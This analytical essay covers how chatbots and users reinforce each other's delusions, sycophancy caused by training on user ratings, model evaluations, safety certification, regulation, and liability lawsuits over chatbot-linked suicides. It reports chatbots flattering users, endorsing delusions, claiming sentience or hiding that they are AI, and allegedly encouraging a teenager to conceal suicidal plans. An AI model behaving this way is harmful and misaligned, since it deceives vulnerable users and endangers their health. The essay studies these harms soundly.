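Mehta and colleagues found that users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot influenced users less strongly but for longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. They conclude that the chatbot acts as a "flywheel" that keeps a delusion going, and that developers should test whether a model can recover after writing something harmful.

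This helps find places to intervene, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame between the chatbot and the user. The chatbot's influence on itself accumulated partly because 28.6% of its messages endorsed delusions, compared with 15.3% of users' messages, and many of its messages were responses to users.

The statistical model fit much better when it included the chatbot's influence on users. This is evidence of feedback, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one message can help predict another without causing it. For example, a week without sleep could make a user more delusional and also change what they ask the chatbot to write. Another complication is that the classifier read the three preceding messages before judging each one, so a delusional message from the chatbot could have made it more likely to mark an ambiguous reply from the user as delusional.

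The researchers also excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so they can't say how often similar chatbot messages leave people unharmed. An experiment could help, but deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical.

Medical records cover more people but contain less detail. Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026) and found 38 whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role (Moore et al.). These figures don't give a rate of harm, because chatbots appear in the notes only if somebody brings them up. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such notes became more common over time, which could reflect more harm, more chatbot use, or more clinicians asking.

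Individual cases usually have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had sent it thousands of messages, starting three months before she reached hospital, but when she arrived she also had a fever and had not slept at all for a week.

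A chat log can show that the chatbot encouraged a delusion, and roughly when, but as in the bromism case, it can't show what would have happened without that encouragement. The user's condition may also drive the chatbot use, since someone who is manic may well write thousands of messages. Some of these disputes are now in court, but systematic evidence is scarce. Of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots on written scenarios.

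### When users' approval trains the model

A slower loop runs through training. Users rate replies, developers train the next version partly on those ratings, and users then rate that version. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model's gain can rise from one version to the next. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Gallacher in which a chatbot's sycophancy changes with users' satisfaction. In that mathematical model, this feedback speeds up delusional spirals and can produce sycophancy that no one designed.

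OpenAI saw something like this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

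The update had done well in tests without users, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

This failure isn't clear evidence that testing with users works better than testing the model alone. OpenAI's user tests measured whether people liked and used the model, not whether it was good for them. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on user approval, so the tests were likely to favour the behaviour they were meant to catch. A static test of whether the model agreed with false claims might have caught the problem with less effort.

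In Sharma and colleagues' study, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. They also gave above-average ratings when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but much lower ratings when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. This suggests that ratings can warn a developer about harms users recognise, but can also reward the model for harms they don't.

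But training on human preferences doesn't always make this worse. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's standard *preference models*, which score replies during training, to choose the best of up to 32 replies. The share of replies that encouraged excessive deference or false beliefs changed little.

The slower loop can also connect people who never meet. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a group of people and an AI that learn from each other can become locked into a false belief. With 100 people and one AI, this happens if each side gives the other's reported beliefs more than a tenth of their full weight. At a tenth, the loop between the AI and one person has a strength of only 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1), far below the threshold of 1, but 100 such loops through the same AI add up to 1.

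Users can therefore help create a flaw that later belongs to the model. Someone who first used ChatGPT on the day of the update had never rated a reply, but the model was already sycophantic. Earlier users' approval helped make it so, but OpenAI had decided how much that approval should count.

### A policy for every kind of user

A model usually doesn't change within a single conversation. Its replies change because the text it receives gets longer. A model can be described as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply, given any conversation so far. If two people sent the same messages and received the same replies, the probabilities for the next reply would be the same for both. How a model responds to frightened, lonely or grandiose users is therefore a property of the model, even though each user sees different replies.

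Testing a model alone is still useful when the user and model influence each other. In the invented example, a tester could find the model's gain of 0.9 by sending it messages with different levels of conviction and measuring the replies. The tester would then know that conviction grows only in users whose gain is above 1.11, but not how many such users there are.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested policies in roughly this way. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and graded its reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of replies, while a version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%. Every model received the same conversations, so a gap this large is strong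 evidence that models contribute differently to these loops.

Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A policy that looks safe in a short test may therefore be less safe after weeks of conversation. Many deployed systems also remember earlier conversations, and this test did not include that memory, so testers need to examine the policy of the whole system and not just the model.

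The test also never fed a model's replies back into the conversation. Each model continued an exchange that another model had helped create. On its own, it might never have reached that point, or it might have led the same user into a different kind of trouble. A continuing conversation needs a user to reply, and researchers often simulate one, as in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). But whoever designs a simulated user also influences its gain, so a spiral in such a test may come partly from the designer's assumptions.

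Developers can replay a conversation to a model with one message changed, but they can't do the same with a person. They are therefore likely to learn much more about how their models contribute to a feedback loop than about how many users would respond strongly enough to keep it growing.

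## What a safety certificate for a model can cover

A safety certificate is a claim that a product does no more than a stated amount of harm. For a model, the claim has to specify the version, the deployed system, the users, the uses and the rate of harm, so "This model is safe" is too vague. Somebody could check a claim that version 3 of the model, in the company's own app with its usual safeguards, seriously harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the adults who ask it about diet in a month.

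Risk also accumulates over a month. If each conversation carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, someone who had 500 conversations would face a total risk of about 5%.

### An average, a group or the worst-off user

Even with those details filled in, "fewer than 1 in 10,000" can mean three things. Let *h*(*u*) be the probability that user *u* comes to serious harm because of the model, and let *r* be the highest rate the certificate allows.

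| Form of certificate | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Average user | The mean of *h*(*u*) over all users is at most *r* |
| Named groups | The mean of *h*(*u*) within each named group is at most *r* |
| Worst-off user | *h*(*u*) is at most *r* for every user |

A limit on the average rate of harm gives small groups little protection. If the limit is *r* and a group makes up a share *s* of users, the group's rate can be as high as *r*/*s*, because all the harm could fall on its members. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a group containing 1% of users could face a rate of 1 in 100.

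Group limits are also less sensitive to changes in the mix of users. Suppose a regulator allows 6 harms per 100 conversations. The invented model A, with 12 harms among trusting users and 2 among sceptical ones, fails an average limit if half of users are trusting but passes if only 10% are. Under a group limit, model A fails and model B, with 4 and 6, passes, whatever the mix. But someone has to name the groups in advance, and a group's average can still hide members who are much worse off.

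The certificate that is strictest about users sets a limit even for the worst-off user. A trial can't establish that limit, because nobody knows who the worst-off user is. Testers would have to establish it from the model alone, by showing that the model gives dangerous advice with a probability of at most *r*, whatever the conversation so far. This would be enough because no user can follow dangerous advice more often than the model gives it. But testers can't try every possible conversation, and a search that finds no dangerous answer doesn't prove that there are none. The limit is most realistic for content that a model can always refuse to produce.

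### How many users a trial needs

Average and group limits do allow testing on people, but the numbers are large. If each user independently comes to harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three* in statistics, a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody comes to harm supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the risk of harm. If 1% of them belong to a vulnerable group, the trial includes 30 such people and can only show that their risk is below about 10%.

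| Claim | Users needed if none comes to harm |
|---|---|
| Average rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The same limit for a group of 1%, with users recruited at random | 3 million |
| The same limit for that group, recruited directly | 30,000 |
| The same limit for 20 separate groups, with 95% confidence in all 20 | 1.2 million |

The last row needs 60,000 people per group instead of 30,000 because each extra limit is another chance to pass a group by luck. A single harm in the trial would also raise the numbers, from 30,000 to about 47,000 in the first row. Akbulut and colleagues' study of manipulation had 10,101 participants. Even if all of them had used the same model and none had come to serious harm, the limit would have been about 1 in 3,400.

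These figures assume that researchers can tell when the model caused a harm. Most serious harms, such as hospitalisation, also happen to people who never use a chatbot, so a trial needs a comparison group. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people would be harmed without using the chatbot. To show that the chatbot adds less than 1 in 10,000 to this, researchers would need about 540,000 people in each group, even if the trial found the same rate of harm in both groups.

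### Drugs and medical devices

Drug regulators don't try to rule out rare harms before approval. Under the international guideline ICH E1, which covers long-term drugs for conditions that aren't life-threatening, about 1,500 people should take a drug first, including at least 100 for a year. The minimum of 100 is based on the rule of three: if none of 100 people has a serious side effect in a year, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%.

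Trials can miss rare harms, as they did with RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who did not receive the vaccine. The difference was not statistically significant, and the vaccine went on sale in the US in 1998. Within a year, reports of further cases led health officials to suspend its use, and later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

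When regulators know which people a drug endangers, they can add a *contraindication*, an instruction not to give those people the drug. The HIV drug abacavir can cause a severe allergic reaction, mainly in people with a particular gene variant, so doctors test for the variant and don't prescribe the drug to carriers. The approval then works like a group limit that excludes carriers.

Medical devices are a closer parallel to chatbots, since an infusion pump can work perfectly and still deliver a fatal dose if a nurse misreads the screen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants manufacturers to watch representative users attempt the tasks where a mistake could do serious harm. Instead of "user error", its guidance uses the term *use error* for something a user does, or fails to do, that the manufacturer did not expect and that could cause harm, unless device failure was the only cause.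 The term doesn't imply that the user was careless, so it is still possible to ask whether the design made the mistake likely.

The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. By the arithmetic above, if none of the 15 made a mistake, that would only show that the rate is below about 18%. But these tests are reasonably good at their purpose, which is finding design flaws. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of exposing a problem that affects one user in ten, though only a 14% chance if it affects one in a hundred. A similar test of a health chatbot could well have exposed the incomplete opening messages that Bean and colleagues found, since more than half of the conversations they read began with one.

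The comparison with drugs and devices has several limits. A drug's approval covers particular conditions and doses, while people can ask a general-purpose chatbot about anything for as long as they like. Usually no doctor checks for contraindications, and the company may not know that a user is 13, pregnant or manic. A label advising people prone to delusions not to use the chatbot would depend on those people recognising that it applied to them. Monitoring is also harder, because doctors record the drugs they prescribe but learn about a patient's chatbot use only if somebody mentions it.

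Updates are probably the biggest difference, since a developer may replace a model before a trial of 30,000 people has finished. Strictly, each update resets the count of users without harm to zero. US law partly addresses this problem for medical devices. Since 2022, it has let manufacturers get planned software changes approved in advance. This works when a manufacturer can specify what will change, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour in ways nobody planned, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

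Developers have one advantage over drug companies. They can give an update to a random 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and withdraw the update within hours. With ten million users, that 1% is 100,000 people, three times the number required in the first row of the table. But it is hard to find out what happened to them, because chat logs rarely show whether someone went to hospital.

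### Certifying a component

Engineers sometimes certify a part before anyone has decided what it will go into. The car industry calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. McDermid and colleagues find this difficult in practice and give the example of an electric motor that one of them advised on. A carmaker might fit a motor to every wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model can be deployed in far more arrangements than a motor.

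McDermid and colleagues call safety work on the model "upstream" and safety work on a product in its setting "downstream". Downstream engineers often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues propose building the safety case from modules. One module would use evaluations of the general-purpose model to make claims about its abilities and safeguards. Another would cover the whole system, including the hazards of its setting and any human oversight.

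Under this plan, a certificate for the model would be more like a component's data sheet than a verdict on the finished product. It would describe how the model tends to fail, and the maker of a medical app would work out how each failure could harm a patient. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for translating general failures into specific hazards.

They also warn about *common mode failures*, in which several safeguards fail in the same way at once. Suppose a chatbot and a second model that checks its answers each miss 1 dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the two models learned from the same data and miss the same answers, 1 in 100 still does. The failure rates certified for separate components therefore can't be multiplied to get a rate for the whole system unless the components fail independently.

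### Certifying behaviour instead of outcomes

A certificate can also cover only what a model does, and not how much harm follows. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take this approach to emotional dependence on chatbots in *EUDAIMONIA*. They wrote a design code after consulting psychologists and people who work on safety at AI companies. Under the code, a chatbot should not, among other things, hide that it is an AI from someone who seems to think it is a person, invent a personal life, flatter users, offer itself as a substitute for human relationships, or try to prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted.

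To turn the code into a test, the researchers searched 1.4 million opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, looking for ones that led to violations. They kept 322 and added 647 that AI models had rewritten from similar messages. Each of 26 models answered every message once, with no live users involved. Another AI model then checked the answers for particular violations, making 3,147 checks per model.

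Huang and colleagues released the messages and the results for 22 models in May 2026, then added four newer models. Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8%. The rate was 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 67.3% for Grok 3, which was 19 months older than Grok 4.7. But Grok 4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI, so people reading a certificate based on the overall rate could miss a serious weakness.

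Grok 4.7 had a violation rate of 13.8% in a test for which the researchers chose messages that had already provoked violations from at least one older model. This selection makes the test good for comparing models but unsuitable for estimating how often users meet the behaviour in ordinary conversations.

The results also apply mainly to first replies. When the researchers tested 16 models on later turns of real conversations, the ranking was broadly similar (rank correlation 0.73), but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th. A certificate based on opening messages would have misled anyone who has long conversations with those two models.

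Huang and colleagues say they measure precursors of harm, not harm itself. They base the link between the two partly on research into human relationships, in which flattery and self-disclosure increase liking, and partly on lawsuits over a few severe cases. The trials by Kirk and colleagues give the link some experimental support, because warmer models made people more attached. But warmth had no detectable effect on mental health in those trials, so a model that passes this test might reduce attachment without preventing much illness.

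Behaviour is easier to attribute than harm, since a model that claims to have had a childhood breaks the code no matter who is reading. The user still matters somewhat, because an informed adult may override most of these defaults, for example by asking for role-play. The same sentence can therefore break the code in one conversation and be requested fiction in another. The test leaves out the code's rules about notifications and time limits because they concern the deployed system or long-term use.

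### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. The EU's AI Office was due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

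Stricter rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on the same day, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later, but an amendment published in July 2026 postponed both. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Developers will have to test these systems against thresholds set in advance and consider whether the systems are likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. The Act allows testing in real-world conditions but doesn't require it. A general chatbot that answers a question about replacing salt would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

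Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they meet their duties for models. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluation methods it lists include *human uplift studies*, in which people attempt a dangerous task with or without a model's help. These studies test users, but mainly to find out what users could do to others. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, which can include collecting feedback from users.

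The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to testing the model and user together. Its research programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), has three levels of testing. *Model testing* uses fixed prompts, *red teaming* uses people who try to make the system fail, and *field testing* uses people who interact with it more or less normally. NIST expects field tests to reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an exchange contributed to a good or bad outcome. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

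NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk of invalid or unreliable output.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Scores can't be compared between rows because the tasks differ. Within a row, scores vary a lot with the level of testing. With fixed prompts, the meal planner got its worst score and the TV application got its best. Part of this variation may come from the scoring, since the field-test scores include people's answers to a questionnaire and the model-testing scores don't.

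The meal planner's risk score was 2.03 based on field testers' answers and 3.56 based on the ratings of trained annotators who read the field-test conversations. Users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, or the scores may differ only because the two groups answered different questions. NIST also asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, the question closest to reliance, but left the answers out of these example scores. The annotators covered 508 conversations across all levels of testing, far too few to set a useful limit on how often a rare harm occurs.

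The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised outside audits, in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems. Mascellino mentions no tests on users.

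According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A chatbot designed to be warm and confident could pass such an audit and still lead people to follow its mistakes. McDermid and colleagues explain that safety engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. The car industry now assesses the *safety of the intended function* separately.

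*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The government also reviews new models under a separate voluntary framework, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether those reviews involve any users.

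## How the law divides responsibility

In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter*, a 1991 California case, an assailant attacked a customer in a bar's car park. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the assailant, 20% to the bar for its poor security, and 5% to the customer. Lawyers call an injury like this *indivisible*, because nobody could have identified which part of it each party caused.

Jurors can still assign percentages because they are dividing responsibility for the harm, not its causes. Their shares must total 100%, whereas attributable fractions can total more. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, recommends weighing how each person's conduct created the risk, including whether they knew about the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. It gives no formula for combining these two factors, so different juries can reach different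 percentages on the same evidence.

Before a jury divides responsibility, the injured person or their family must show that the defendant is liable. Suits over chatbots mostly rely on *negligence*, which means a lack of reasonable care, and *strict product liability*, which applies to a defective product however careful its maker was. A safety certificate may help a developer show that it took care, but it usually doesn't rule out liability.

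### Which causes count

Both kinds of claim require a *factual cause*. Most American states use the but-for test. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, a test that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). In that case, a 12-year-old boy drowned on a trip with another family, and the jury found the family negligent but not a cause of his death. California's Supreme Court rejected the jury instruction on "proximate" cause, partly because jurors might have taken it to mean the cause nearest in time or place, which in a chatbot case would nearly always be the user.

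The substantial-factor test usually includes the but-for test, since conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is when independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. A plaintiff only has to prove that causation is more than 50% likely. When the evidence is purely statistical, some courts have therefore asked whether the product more than doubled the risk.

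In the earlier invented table, the risky model raised the rate of harm from 2 to 10 per 10,000 among vulnerable users, and from 1 to 2 among the rest. The probability that the model caused a given vulnerable user's harm is therefore 80%, well above the required threshold of more than 50%. For any other harmed user, it is exactly 50%, which just falls short. A user's vulnerability can therefore make it easier to prove that the model was a cause. A chat log could change either probability substantially, because it is evidence about one person rather than a group.

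*Proximate cause* limits liability to harms closely enough related to the risk the defendant created. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong address for a clinic and a car hits him on the way there, the wrong address is a but-for cause of his injuries. But a developer has to be careful about addresses because a wrong one may delay someone's treatment, not because he may be hit by a car on the way.

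### Defects, warnings and misuse

California has two tests for a *design defect*, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

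Causation concerns one person, but the risk-benefit test covers everyone who uses the product. The two can lead to different results when there is a crossover interaction, meaning that one model is safer for some users and the other is safer for the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trusting user is harmed while using model A, and that model B would have cut her risk from 12 in 100 to 4. If only 10% of users are trusting, switching everyone to model B would raise the average risk from 3.0 to 5.8 in 100. The developer could argue that model A is the better design, even if it probably caused her injury. Her best reply might be that the developer could have offered both models.

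*Failure to warn* covers dangers that the manufacturer knew or could have known about and that ordinary users wouldn't recognise. The plaintiff must also show that an adequate warning would have changed the outcome. That would be hard for the invented sceptics who dismiss every warning as boilerplate, and easier for the man with bromism if he would have heeded a warning that bromide is poisonous.

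Manufacturers have to allow for *foreseeable misuse* too. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under someone changing a light bulb may be defective even though its maker intended it for sitting. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable but careless, it can still reduce the damages awarded.

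### Reducing the award

Until 1975, a Californian whose own negligence contributed to an accident usually recovered no damages. The state's Supreme Court abolished that rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab*, a case brought by a woman who had turned across the path of a speeding taxi. Courts now reduce the award by the plaintiff's share of the fault, however large that share.

*Daly v. General Motors* (1978) extended comparative fault to strict product liability. A driver died after his car hit a barrier and the door flew open. His family blamed the door latch, while General Motors presented evidence that he had been drinking and had not worn his seat belt. Strict liability doesn't depend on fault, so the manufacturer may have no fault to compare with the driver's. Justice Bernard Jefferson objected that jurors had no sensible way to compare a defect with a person's carelessness. The majority accepted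 that the comparison was untidy but thought the results would be fairer.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly advises a man to stop taking a medicine, he has a stroke, and a jury values his losses at $2 million. The jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer and 30% to the man, because he ignored a suggestion to ask his doctor. The developer therefore pays $1.4 million. The 30% doesn't mean that the man's carelessness caused 30% of the stroke, or that more careful users would have 30% fewer strokes.

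The result also depends on where he sues. Since 2023, people in Florida who are more than 50% at fault for their own injury generally recover no damages.

| Share of fault assigned to the user | Award in California | Award in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| 50% | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 60% | $0.8 million | nothing |

Under Florida's rule, a difference of one percentage point in the fault jurors assign can change an award by nearly a million dollars, even though they have no formula for choosing the percentage.

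### Suicide and crime

Lawyers call a later act a *superseding cause* if it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of all liability. Courts traditionally treated suicide this way because they saw it as the person's own free choice. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, a negligent defendant can still be liable if the negligence produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse to kill themselves. Otherwise, the suicide is a superseding cause. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress has less protection.

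The California Supreme Court limited the duty to prevent suicide in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), holding that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot developer could compare its product to those pastors. But *Nally* was about a failure to help, so the comparison is weaker if the chatbot encouraged the suicide or if the plaintiff claims the product was defective.

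Crimes by third parties follow a similar pattern. A crime usually breaks the chain of causation if nobody could have expected it, but not if the risk of that crime was the reason the defendant needed to take care. States disagree about whether a negligent business can then owe less because the criminal was also at fault. In *Weidenfeller*, California reduced what the bar owed for pain and suffering because the assailant was 75% at fault. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 1997, after a shooting in a shop's car park, that a negligent business could not reduce its share because of the gunman's fault. The causes in the two cases were much alike, so the states differ over what a careless business should owe.

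### Two rules for vulnerable users

A defendant *takes the victim as found*. In the standard example, someone carelessly bumps into a person with an unusually thin skull and has to pay for the fracture, even though most people would only have been bruised. The defendant doesn't have to pay for harm that the condition would have caused anyway.

Product liability law treats unusually sensitive people less generously. In *Livingston v. Marie Callender's* (1999), a man with asthma asked whether a restaurant's soup contained monosodium glutamate, and a waitress told him it didn't. He ate it and had a severe reaction. A California appeals court let him pursue a claim for failure to warn, under a rule that applies when a substantial number of people are allergic to an ingredient and either don't know of the danger or wouldn't expect the ingredient in the product. If only a handful of people in the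 world reacted to the soup, the restaurant would normally have no duty to warn them.

So the number of people who share a user's sensitivity affects whether a product is defective or needs a warning, but not how much a liable defendant must pay. A user with a very rare sensitivity may fail to establish liability, in which case the thin-skull rule doesn't apply. If the product is also unreasonably dangerous to ordinary users, the same person can recover in full, even if their injury is far worse than an ordinary user's would have been.

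A suit filed in San Francisco in 2026 raises both issues. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he proves a defect, OpenAI can't get the award reduced just because someone without the disorder wouldn't have been harmed. But it could argue that his delusions would have worsened without ChatGPT, or that his reaction was too unusual for the design to be at fault.

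Bipolar disorder isn't rare, since the US National Institute of Mental Health estimates that 2.8% of American adults have it in a given year. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was roughly 560,000 of its 800 million users. But the allergy rule depends on how many people react badly, and most people with bipolar disorder who use a chatbot may come to no harm. His better argument is probably that he described his delusions to ChatGPT. A company that sells peanuts can't tell which customers are allergic, but ChatGPT, like the waitress, had the relevant information before it replied.

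Lawyers also bring cases in which the user had no apparent vulnerability. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that sues technology companies, represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide. The family alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The lack of such a history would leave OpenAI with fewer alternative causes to suggest, but a jury may find it harder to believe that conversations alone could have this effect on a healthy boy.

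### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and for wrongful death, unfair business practices and the losses Adam himself suffered.

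They allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper, became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and eventually gave him information about methods and encouraged him to hide his intentions. They attribute this to OpenAI's design choices, including memory, human-like manners, sycophancy, and an instruction not to change the subject or leave the conversation when users discussed suicide. They also prepare for the argument that suicide is a superseding cause by calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

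As part of their evidence on causation, they compare Adam's use before and after February 2025, when they allege OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm. They say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But a boy whose condition was getting worse for other reasons might also have written more often and more about self-harm, so the increase alone can't show that the new rules caused his decline. The transcripts are likely to be better evidence, since they show what the model wrote at each stage.

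OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Futurism, it argues in its answer that any harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by Adam's misuse. That phrase covers factual cause, proximate cause and comparative fault. PC Gamer reports that the company also relies on its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

The terms are a weak basis for a complete misuse defence, because forbidding a use shows that the company foresaw it. OpenAI's claims about the conversations are stronger. Its lawyers say that ChatGPT directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder. If so, a jury might assign him part of the fault, though it would have to judge him against a reasonably careful person of his age. But referrals don't cancel out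 harmful replies, and a safeguard that a distressed teenager can easily get around may itself be a design defect. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI built it to work.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the company's response includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life, and that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The facts about his mental health and life could help OpenAI if they show that he would have died even without ChatGPT. Under the thin-skull rule, they would help much less if they show only that he was more easily harmed than other boys.

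No jury has decided these questions. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge placed Raine's case in a joint proceeding with about a dozen others, which Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) describes as a way to handle shared evidence and legal issues. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

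### Suits over medical advice

Two other California suits are closer to ordinary over-reliance. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

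The pastor has to show that he would otherwise have sought help in time. OpenAI might cite the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people using models chose the right level of care about as often as people without an assigned model. But that result is an average, so it would do little to rebut evidence from a log that ChatGPT told this man to wait. Comparative fault is likely to matter more here than in the suicide cases, since a jury may ask why an adult with worsening symptoms did not call a doctor.

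### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent American case of this kind ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the app's human-like characters had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship that contributed to his death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' messages as speech and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

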